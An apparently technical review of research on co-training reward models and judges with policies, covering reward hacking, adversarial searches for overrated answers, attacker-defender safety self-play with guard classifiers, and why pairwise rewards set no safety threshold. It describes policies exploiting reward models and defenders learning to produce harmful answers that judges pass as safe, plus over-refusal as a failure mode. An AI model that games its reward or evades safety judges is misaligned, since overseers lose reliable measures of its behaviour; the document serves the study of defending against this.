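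The policies did seem to improve. With DPO, the policy trained on the new reward model beat its starting model in 74.2% of comparisons, compared with 68.9% for the policy trained on the ordinary one. Both lost about 15%, so the improvement came from turning ties into wins. But GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and it had also written the golden answers. The automatic scores came from reward models built on the same base model and trained on the HH training set, which includes the pairs that the co-trained judges learned from, so they could easily share those judges' biases. People compared answers to only 100 prompts, so even a 60% win rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%.

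It is also unclear how much the game itself contributed. The scorer trained only on HH gave a policy fine-tuned directly on GPT-4's golden answers a higher score than three of the six policies trained with the new reward models.

In round 2, the sequential reward model's accuracy on the old pairs was 63.6%, compared with 67.1% for the main version, and its calibration error was more than three times as high. Yet the policy trained on it got the highest average score of any in that round. In round 3, the same approach failed to improve the policy, even though the reward model's accuracy had risen slightly to 64.2%. Accuracy on the old pairs was therefore a poor guide to policy performance in both rounds.

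Cheng and colleagues link the failure to the high calibration error, but that error had barely changed since round 2, when training went well. Repeated training on the same human pairs may have contributed, since further training on those pairs alone more than doubled the original reward model's calibration error. The paper reports only one sequence of rounds, so chance could also have played a role.

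### Assuming that the policy's answer is worse

Training on new answers exposes the reward model to what the language model now writes, but the reward model can learn whether those answers are good only from their labels. If the labels have the same bias that the language model is exploiting, retraining will reinforce the error. Apart from what it retains from older labels, the reward model can therefore be only as accurate as the source of its new ones.

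Cheng and colleagues assume that the golden answer is always better than the policy's, so labeling a pair takes no further work once the golden answers exist. In 2023 this assumption was probably right most of the time, since GPT-4 was far stronger than the policies, but it becomes less accurate as the policy improves. If the share of pairs in which the policy's answer is better rises from 5% to 40%, so does the share of false labels.

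The assumption can also teach the reward model to value incidental differences. For example, people might like long and short answers equally, while GPT-4's answer is the longer one in 90% of the pairs that differ in length. If such pairs are equally common in both sets of training data and nothing else about the answers matters, the best fit gives the longer answer a probability of

( 0.9 + β₂ · 0.5 ) / ( 1 + β₂ )

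This is 70% with β₂ = 1 and 58% with β₂ = 4. The human pairs pull the reward model back towards the correct 50%, which helps to explain why accuracy fell so much without them, but they do not remove the bias completely.

Assumed labels are easier to defend when the aim is to copy another model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a smaller student model on a teacher's answers, with a discriminator that learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Because the goal is to match the teacher, labeling its answer as the better one cannot be wrong in the same way, though the student may still copy the teacher's mistakes.

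### Labels checked by rules

In mathematics, a program can check many of the new answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used such checks to update a reward model at every step of the policy's training. The reward model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, takes a problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is right.

Like other rule-based verifiers, the program rejects many correct answers. On a test set of mathematics answers, 96% of those it accepted were right (345 of 360), but so were 28% of those it rejected (204 of 738). Treating every rejected answer as a bad example would therefore have trained the reward model on many false labels.

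Hong and colleagues took good examples from the policy's accepted solutions. To make bad examples, they had another language model rewrite an accepted solution so that it ended in a wrong answer, and repeated this until the program rejected the result. The reward model then learned to score the original above the altered version. If the policy had written no accepted solution to a problem, they did not train the reward model on that problem.

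They trained two small policies with GRPO and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rules alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues print 38.9% for the Qwen policy with the fixed reward model, but the five scores they list for it average 29.2%.)

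With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward rose sharply to almost 1.0 after about 120 steps while its accuracy fell. With the co-trained reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the benchmark for judging mathematics answers alone, where the fixed reward model scored 89.4% and the co-trained one stayed at about 89.7% throughout.

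This is good evidence that co-training can prevent a collapse when its labels are mostly right, but the benefit over using the rules directly was only half a percentage point, and both policies were small. It is also unclear why the method works. The bad examples are altered versions of correct solutions, so they may not resemble the worthless answers a policy learns to produce because a fixed reward model scores them highly. Hong and colleagues did not isolate the part of the update that prevented the collapse.

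*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gives the judge a more detailed task. Its verifier is a language model that labels each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives an overall verdict. The training data has no labels for individual steps. The verifier receives a reward when its overall verdict agrees with a rule-based check of the final answer, plus a smaller one for following the required format. The policy takes three training steps for each one the verifier takes.

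The policy got most problems wrong early on, so the verifier quickly learned to earn its reward by calling every solution incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, that strategy is right 90% of the time but gives the policy nothing to learn from. The team prevented this by weighting each class by one over the square root of its size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 right ones, each right solution then counts three times as much as each wrong one.

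After 200 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the verifier averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it trained on final answers alone. Its average on four other kinds of reasoning task rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. The verifier also became fairly good at finding faulty steps, although it had learned only from final answers.

To separate the effects of training each model, the team ran a smaller experiment on a word puzzle with known correct steps. Training both models gave the best results. When the verifier stayed fixed, its poor feedback left the policy worse than one with no verifier. When the policy stayed fixed, the verifier soon stopped improving because it received no new kinds of solution.

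*RL Tango* does not test whether a co-trained verifier can be trusted on its own, because the rule-based check always supplied most of the policy's reward. In the main GRPO experiment, the verifier's share started at 10% and shrank to 0.1% during training to limit reward hacking. Neither this method nor that of Hong and colleagues applies directly to tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good.

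### New labels in every round

For open-ended writing, the obvious solution is to collect new preference labels on the policy's current answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reference judge chose the better one. They trained a new reward model on these labels, then used PPO to optimise a policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

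Relabelling made over-optimization much milder. In the first round, the policy's score from the reference judge fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth round it stayed positive past that point. The gap between the reward model's scores and the reference judge's scores also narrowed from round to round. The gains were small after the third round, though, and some over-optimization remained in every version. Each new reward model matched the reference judge fairly well on answers like those it had trained on, and less well as the policy moved further from them. New labels therefore shift the range of answers on which the reward model is reliable, but the policy can still move outside that range before the next round.

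Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds, and on all the labels collected so far. Training on all the labels worked best. This advantage does not come only from keeping examples of old mistakes in the training data, because having more data also reduces over-optimization. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well, at least at the smaller size.

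*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to training a student model to copy a teacher. The discriminator trains on answers from both earlier and current versions of the student, while the student trains only on its newest answers. Including the older answers reduced the error in the discriminator's rewards.

A better reward model could not always repair a policy that an earlier one had damaged. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version in every round was the most reliable approach. When they continued from the latest policy instead, its average reference score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. After long training, the policy's answers varied too little for it to find better ones. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did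 not fix the worst cases.

These results probably overstate the benefit of relabelling somewhat. The same reference judge supplied the labels and measured the outcome, so the labels had no errors by that standard. Human labels are noisier, and labellers may share some of the preferences that a policy learns to exploit. All the models were also tiny by current standards.

Collecting labels more often does not guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model and the language model in turn as new choices arrive from a simulated labeller. In its experiments, earlier methods of this type improved the language model for a number of batches and then made it much worse. The new method avoided this by adding an adjustment to the language model's training, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge".

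Some researchers try to update the reward model without new outside labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this with groups of the policy's latest answers, using only signals from within the training process. This saves money on labeling and may make the reward model's scores more consistent on new text. But if the reward model wrongly prefers padded answers, its own scores contain no evidence of the mistake. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes from earlier work that entirely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge and that outside human preference data remains necessary. It also warns that a policy and its judge may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

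### Searching for overrated answers

Co-training normally reveals the reward model's mistakes only when the policy happens to find them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that searches for these mistakes beforehand by training a separate policy solely to write answers that the reward model overrates.

It is hard to tell that an answer is overrated without asking a person, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. The adversarial policy receives a high reward when the target reward model scores its answer above the starting policy's average and the second reward model scores it very low. The researchers then keep only the answers for which the two models' scores differ by an unusually large amount.

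A larger reward model's scores served as the measure of answer quality. Among ordinary answers, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the adversarial policy's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. This suggests that penalising every small disagreement during training mostly adds noise, while very large disagreements are worth investigating.

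The method found errors in three of the strongest public reward models of the time. Human annotators compared the adversarial answers with ordinary ones, using 50 pairs for each reward model and method, and agreed in 79% to 100% of cases that the reward model had preferred the worse answer. Language models judged these pairs less reliably. For one of the reward models, people confirmed 83% of the errors, but Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters confirmed only 24%. A developer who had relied on Llama for new labels would have kept most of the mistakes.

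Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its original training data. Each pair labels an adversarial answer as worse than an above-average answer from the starting policy. They then retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the search. After two rounds, the search no longer found errors. The labels are assumed, as in Cheng and colleagues' work, but the filter restricts them to answers that are very likely to be bad. Adding many more such pairs made the trained policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers are too similar to one another.

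The researchers then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on ordinary and repaired reward models and had several larger models judge the results. Quality peaked after about 80 steps with the ordinary reward model, but kept improving for two to three times as long with the repaired one. In a controlled experiment with a reference judge, the repaired model raised the best quality reached during training only slightly, so its main benefit was that training could run longer before quality declined.

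The repair barely changed the reward model's scores on RewardBench, probably because the benchmark contains few answers like those the search produces. The repaired model scored 84.0 overall, compared with 83.3 for the ordinary one, and did slightly worse on the safety prompts, with 85.1 compared with 85.4.

Adv-RM takes about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF. It also cannot find an error that both reward models make, since they would then agree. Its search eventually stops finding errors, but another policy might still find some.

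Two methods leave the reward model unchanged and add a separate component to detect exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues train one policy to search for weaknesses in the reward model and an "auditor" to recognise the resulting answers from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead has a language model read the policy's answers during training and describe any reward hacking it detects. A judge then lowers the reward for later answers that show the described behaviour. This method can respond to a new exploit within the same training run if the language model recognises it as one.

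## Who judges safety in self-play, and does training that judge in the loop help?

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It needed no reward model because the rules of each game determine who wins. Safety researchers have since built a similar game for language models, in which an attacker model disguises a harmful request and a defender model answers it. No fixed rules determine the winner of this game, so a judge, usually another language model, decides it by labelling the answer harmful or safe.

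If a is the attacker's prompt, d the defender's answer and r the judge's score, the two models train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over attacker, max over defender: E[ r(a, d) ]

The judge's mistakes therefore affect both models. When the judge passes a type of harmful answer as safe, the defender earns a reward for writing it. The attacker loses those exchanges, so training steers it away from the prompts that led to them, and neither model gains by exposing the mistake. When the judge wrongly flags a type of harmless answer, the attacker earns a reward for drawing it out, and the defender learns to avoid it.

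The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. This rate also depends on a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and it is weaker evidence of progress when the same judge supplied the training reward.

### A safety theorem and what it assumes

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The judge is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard classifier that stays fixed throughout. It labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. A defender could otherwise win every round by refusing everything, so half of the training requests are harmless, and refusing those lowers its reward.

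Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use nearly the same scheme with separate attacker and defender models. They give harmfulness a weight of 1 and refusal a weight of 0.5, which leads to these rewards for the defender:

| Request | Judge's label for the answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmful | Safe, not a refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1.5 |
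| Harmless | Safe, not a refusal | +1.5 |
| Harmless | Safe refusal | +0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −0.5 |

If the judge labels a harmful answer to a harmful request as safe, the answer earns 0.5, less than the 1.5 for refusing. This gives the defender some protection against the judge's errors, but only if the judge has labelled the request correctly. If the judge labels the request harmless, the same answer earns 1.5 and a refusal earns only 0.5. Self-RedTeam partly avoids this problem by giving the attacker a bonus when WildGuard's label for the rewritten prompt matches the label of the original request, but this also makes training favour attacks that WildGuard can still recognise.

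Liu and colleagues prove that at the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender answers every prompt safely. The theorem covers a version of the game in which a harmful answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt drew a harmful answer. The attacker could hold the defender to −1 by always sending that prompt, so its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every request. It would therefore gain by switching to refusals, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

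"Safely" here means the judge gives the answer a score of at least 0. If the judge passes a whole class of dangerous answers, a defender that writes them can still satisfy the theorem. The proof also requires that refusals never score below 0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee training will reach an equilibrium.

Another gap appears when the defender's answers vary at random. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem then guarantees only a non-negative average reward for each prompt. For example, a defender might answer a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, scoring −1, and safely the rest of the time, scoring 0.5. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, which meets the condition. Wen and colleagues' own theorem for MAGIC closes this gap by requiring the defender to respond as well as possible to each prompt separately, so every answer it might give has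 a reward of at least 0. But they also define safety by the reward, so their theorem still depends on an accurate judge.

### Training the defender alone

Liu and colleagues also trained a defender alone on a fixed set of attack prompts. By WildGuard's labels, its responses to those prompts soon became almost entirely harmless, while the self-play defender started poorly and improved gradually. But the self-play defender was safer on other test prompts. The table gives attack success rates for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

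| Benchmark of attack prompts | Before training | Defender trained alone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |

A near-perfect training score mainly showed that the defender had learned to handle a fixed set of attacks. Self-play keeps the attacks changing and varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

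The advantage was smaller in the final version of Self-RedTeam. Self-play alone had cut the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on a general instruction-following test from 36.9% to 21.0%, so the researchers added training on ordinary helpful answers, which raised it to 38.1%. When both methods included this training, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% of the time against the defender trained alone. On DAN, the rates were nearly equal, at 10.6% and 10.4%.

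In one MAGIC experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against an attacker that was frozen after its initial training. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defender 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% under full MAGIC, in which both models kept training. But the defender complied with only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, compared with 94.5% under full MAGIC. Continuing to train the attacker made the defender more useful but not safer in this experiment.

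### When the training judge also marks the test

Most of the Self-RedTeam results come from the same family of safety tests as the training judge, WildGuard, so the defender might only have learned what WildGuard accepts. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this, one of which comes from retraining a 7-billion-parameter defender with a different guard classifier, Qwen3Guard. When WildGuard judged the responses, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against this defender 44.1% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the defender trained with WildGuard. Quirks unique to WildGuard are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, though the two guards could share blind spots.

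The second reason is that the defenders also improved against attacks that adapt to their answers, as judged by GPT-4o or a HarmBench classifier. Attack success rates fell by an average of 31% in relative terms, but the improvement varied widely. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate under multi-turn attacks fell only from 88% to 80%.

Their third reason is that some benchmarks come with predefined labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the labels describe the prompts, so a classifier or another rule still has to decide whether the defender refused.

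*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Safety Self-Play, in which one model again plays both attacker and defender. An external language model scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The defender's reward is (5 − score) / 4 and the attacker's is (score − 1) / 4, so the two add up to 1. Training reduced the success rates of six kinds of attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 39–95% to 1–3%.

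Those results used the same scoring protocol, in which a score of 3 or more counts as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such judges agreed closely with human experts. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate on answers from a defender trained to get favorable scores from it.

MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard as the judge in training and in most of its tests, but Wen and colleagues ran some tests with GPT-4o. The attack success rates below are for HarmBench's harmful requests before any attacker rewrites them. All three defenders are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

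| Defender | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The two judges report almost the same rate of harmful answers for the original model but very different rates for the trained ones. MAGIC cut the rate to about a thirteenth of the original according to Qwen3Guard, but only to about half according to GPT-4o. Training against Qwen3Guard can't fully explain this gap, because the Self-RedTeam defender shows a similar one and its standard training judge was WildGuard. Both defenders may have learned to write answers that guard classifiers tend to pass.

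The test procedures may also explain some of the gap. The two columns come from separate evaluations, and the one with Qwen3Guard cuts answers to 512 tokens before judging them. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 5, gives a finer and stricter signal. But they count an attack as successful only if GPT-4o gives the top score, which should make successes rarer. MAGIC still has the lowest rate under both judges, so the improvement is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

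(AdvGame, another attacker-defender method, uses a pairwise judge instead of labelling each answer separately.)

### Training a guard classifier against a generator

The judge can also learn from adversarial training. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DuoGuard, a method in which a generator writes examples that a guard classifier gets wrong, and the classifier trains on them. There is no defender in this game. The aim is a small, fast guard that works in several languages, since most public safety data is in English.

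The generator starts from a real example labelled safe or unsafe and writes a new one in the target language. Its instructions tell it to preserve the label. If y is that label and x the new text, the two models play

min over classifier, max over generator: E[ −log p(y|x) ] − β · KL( generator ‖ its starting version )

where p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the inherited label. For a fixed classifier, the best generator multiplies the starting probability of each text by p(y|x)^(−1/β), up to a constant. With β = 1, a text to which the classifier gives the right label with 10% probability gains nine times as much weight as one at 90%.

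Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that, for a suitable β, alternating updates approach it at a steady rate. In practice, they train the generator with DPO, preferring examples the classifier got wrong over those it got right. They add only the misclassified examples to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch each round.

The theorem assumes the inherited labels are true, but a generator may turn an unsafe example into a harmless one by mistake. If the classifier then correctly calls the text safe, the method records an error. Keeping only the errors raises the share of false labels. Suppose 5% of 1,000 generated examples have a false label, and the classifier judges 90% of all examples correctly. It makes 95 real errors on the 950 correctly labelled examples and 45 apparent errors on the 50 falsely labelled ones. The training data then gains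 140 examples, of which 32% have false labels. The generated data clearly needs some kind of filter, and Deng and colleagues use one.

Their classifier has only 0.5 billion parameters. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on six benchmarks in four languages. On average, it beat guards of similar size by more than 20% and larger ones by about 10%. On the English benchmarks, it beat the previous best by nearly 10% and ran 4.5 times as fast. The other guards date from 2024 or earlier and used different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the game. These existing benchmarks also do not test the classifier against a model trained to get its approval.

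### Training the evaluator with the attacker and defender

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) trains the attacker, the defender and the evaluator. Tan and colleagues argue that a fixed judge cannot guide safety training reliably over the long term, because harmfulness depends so much on context. They start with three copies of the same Qwen3 model, one for each role, and update them in turn with GRPO. They ran the experiment with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

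The attacker's reward depends mainly on how often the attacker obtains harmful answers from the defender and several other models. It also includes a bonus for preserving the meaning of the original request and a penalty for repetition. The defender's reward is −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a simple refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. The evaluator labels each answer as one of these three types.

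The evaluator is trained on labels from models outside the game. Several safety models vote on whether each answer is safe, and other models then judge whether it is useful. If three voters were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Shared errors would reduce this benefit, as in an ensemble of reward models. Like other co-trained judges, the evaluator can be only about as reliable as the source of its new labels.

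Giving no reward for refusals encourages helpfulness, but it makes evaluator errors more damaging. Under MAGIC's rewards, a harmful answer that the judge misses usually earns less than a refusal. But in TriPlay-RL, a harmful answer that the evaluator labels helpful earns 1, and a refusal earns 0. A defender therefore gains by writing any type of harmful answer that the evaluator labels helpful more often than harmful.

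| Model size | Evaluator accuracy before training | Evaluator accuracy after training | Defender's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.2% | 56.2% | Falls overall, with fluctuations |
| 8B | 54.9% | 64.3% | Falls overall, with fluctuations |
| 14B | 97.0% | 98.2% | 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024; 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench |

### How a defender can improve under an inaccurate evaluator

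The 4-billion-parameter defender became safer even though its evaluator was right only about half the time. Guessing at random among three labels would be right a third of the time. Whether that accuracy is enough depends on which answers the evaluator gets wrong.

Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of harmful answers, refusals and helpful answers. The table compares an evaluator that makes no errors with three evaluators that each label half of the set correctly. It gives the average reward the defender would earn for each kind of answer.

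| Evaluator's errors | Harmful answer | Refusal | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Spread evenly over all labels | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Catches every harmful answer, but mislabels 75% of refusals as helpful and 75% of helpful answers as refusals | −1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Recognises every refusal, but mislabels 75% of harmful answers as helpful and 75% of helpful answers as harmful | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

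Three evaluators with the same accuracy can affect the defender differently, depending on which errors they make. If the errors are spread evenly, the defender still learns the right behavior, but more slowly, as with a verifier's random errors. An evaluator that confuses only refusals and helpful answers teaches the defender to refuse, which lowers the attack success rate but makes the model less useful. An evaluator that confuses harmful and helpful answers rewards harmful answers.

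Tan and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell which case is closest to theirs. The last case is unlikely, at least for the kinds of answers tested, because attack success rates fell. The defenders mostly kept their scores in mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, but such tests contain few of the harmless requests that an overcautious model would refuse.

The accuracy figures may also understate how well the small evaluators did in training. The test answers came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the researchers prompted to write all three kinds. A defender's answers during training may be easier to tell apart, for example if most are plain refusals or obvious compliance.

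### Did training the evaluator help?

All three evaluators became more accurate, but this was measured on an internal test set of 3,000 answers. The researchers labelled each answer in two automated ways, kept only those on which the labels agreed, and then added an expert check. This makes the labels cleaner but removes borderline cases, where a safety judge is most likely to fail. For example, if 30% of all cases were borderline, an evaluator that is right on 97% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones would be right about 86% of the time.

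The accuracy gap between model sizes is also hard to interpret, and Tan and colleagues do not explain it. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter evaluator was 54.9% accurate and the 14-billion-parameter one was 97.0% accurate, although both belong to the same model family. The smaller models may have struggled with the instructions or the answer format, in which case some of their later improvement came from learning the format.

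The only exact results for defenders come from the 14-billion-parameter model, whose evaluator was 97% accurate before training. Training raised the evaluator's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or 36 more correct labels out of 3,000. The defender's large improvement over the same period could easily have happened with a frozen evaluator.

There is independent evidence that the attacker improved. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the largest attacker's success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 22% to 68%. The paper names no judge for the success rates of attacks against the defenders.

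A direct test would train the same attacker and defender twice, once with a frozen evaluator and once with an evaluator that keeps learning, and have a separate judge score both defenders. Tan and colleagues report no such comparison. Their closest experiment trained the attacker while keeping both the defender and the evaluator fixed. The attacker's outputs became much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.156 against 0.588 for the full method. Because both models were fixed, this result does not separate the evaluator's contribution from the defender's. They also describe the evaluator as strongly resistant to reward hacking, but none of their experiments measures this.

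They are more cautious when discussing ethics, warning that the evaluator's errors may grow over successive rounds and that high-stakes uses need outside validation. The defender's answers go into the evaluator's training data, so if the evaluator and most of the outside models miss the same harm, the evaluator trains on a growing number of harmful answers labelled "helpful".

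## Can a pairwise comparison tell whether an output is safe?

Most judges in attacker-defender games label each answer separately as harmful or safe, whereas a pairwise reward model only compares answers. This may be enough to pick the safer of two answers, but not to block a dangerous one, because comparing answers to the same prompt does not provide a threshold for what counts as safe.

### Why comparisons set no threshold

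Rafailov and colleagues proved that adding an offset c(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to a reward model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, because the offset cancels in the difference between two scores. The training loss doesn't change either, so the offset could be +4 for one prompt and −7 for another, and more pairs of the same kind would not determine its value.

Suppose a user asks in one prompt how to get into a neighbour's email account. Both answers are harmful, but one is vaguer. In another prompt, a user asks how to store leftover rice. Both answers are safe, but one is more complete. Model 1 in the table happens to score every safe answer above zero and every harmful one below zero. Model 2 is the same except that c(x) = 4 for the email prompt.

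| Answer | Harmful? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, vague | yes | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Email, detailed | yes | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Rice, complete | no | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rice, brief | no | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models give the vague email answer an 88% chance of beating the detailed one, and the complete rice answer an 82% chance of beating the brief one. But in Model 2, the vague email answer, which is harmful, outscores both rice answers, which are safe. A threshold high enough to block both email answers therefore blocks the rice answers too, and lowering it enough to pass the brief rice answer lets both email answers through.

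*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to convert scores into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. A simple layer would be σ(a·r + b), with a and b fitted to outputs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. If a is positive, the layer keeps the scores in the same order, so under Model 2 it would still rate the vague email answer as more likely to be safe than either rice answer. To correct this error, the layer would have to take the prompt into account as well as the score, which would make it a safety classifier itself.

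### What pins the scale in practice

Real reward models use the same weights for every prompt, so they cannot freely set c(x) for each one. If many training pairs contain one harmful and one safe answer, the model may learn to score harmful content lower in general, and this can carry over to new prompts to an extent that depends on the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect. A dataset that compares poems with poems and code with code gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The same would apply if all the pairs on one dangerous topic contained two harmful answers.

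Developers can also pin the scale with regularization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed to do this for their ensembles, since the median or minimum of several scores means nothing if each reward model has its own c(x). They added a small penalty proportional to

( r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected) )²

which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. A sufficiently flexible model would then score the email answers +1.0 and −1.0, and the rice answers +0.75 and −0.75. This gives the members of an ensemble a common scale, but the vague email answer now scores higher than both safe answers. The penalty puts zero in the middle of each pair, regardless of what the pair contains.

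Comparing answers to different prompts would help more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to keep comparisons within one prompt, and argues that pairs from different prompts can improve label quality because their scores differ more on average. For safety, labellers could say whether the email answer or the rice answer is more harmful. With enough comparisons across prompts, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset, and a modest number of absolute labels could determine it.

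Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained only on absolute labels for single outputs, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem.

### When both answers are harmful

The "chosen" answer in a preference pair is only the better of the two. If both are harmful, a pairwise reward model learns to prefer the less harmful answer, and best-of-n selection will return it.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labellers reject all the answers. If the option to reject has a reward fixed at 0, the probability that a labeller chooses answer i is

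exp( Rᵢ ) / ( 1 + Σ exp( Rⱼ ) )

where the sum runs over all the answers and the 1 represents rejection. For two answers with rewards of 1.0 and −0.5, the labeller chooses the better one 63% of the time, chooses the other 14% of the time and rejects both 23% of the time. Adding 2 to both rewards would leave the odds between the answers unchanged but cut the predicted rejection rate to 4%, which the labellers' choices would contradict. The offset is therefore no longer free, and a positive reward means that a typical labeller would sooner accept the answer than reject it.

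Even with a meaningful zero, choosing from more candidates lets more bad answers through. Rho and Lee tested this on a toy task in which a model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews, and a review was acceptable if its sentiment was positive. A sentiment classifier simulated the labellers and also measured the results. The reward model accepted 104 unacceptable reviews with one candidate and 210 with the best of 32, although average quality improved. On a difficult prompt almost every candidate is bad, and each additional one is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad answer.

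Rho and Lee compensate by raising the threshold τ with the number of candidates N, so that

F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(τ) is the share of answers to difficult prompts that score below τ. If 90% of such answers score below zero, the best of 32 has to reach the 99.7th percentile. Generating two batches of 16 with raised thresholds reduced the false acceptances from 210 to 63, and the share of unacceptable reviews that passed from 54.1% to 15.8%. That would still be a high rate for a safety filter. The thresholds also assume an unchanged policy, since training against the reward model would alter F.

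### Cycles, order and mixed criteria

A judge that reads two answers together can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A scalar reward model cannot represent this cycle, because its scores put the answers in a single order. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for inconsistent preferences in UltraFeedback using two Llama 3 models as judges. A beat B and B beat C, but A did not beat C, in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

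Cycles matter when a developer uses a pairwise judge for best-of-n selection. The procedure in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next answer. If the judge's preferences form the cycle above, the shuffle alone determines which answer the user gets. C wins if the order is A, B, C; A wins if it is B, C, A; and B wins if it is C, A, B.

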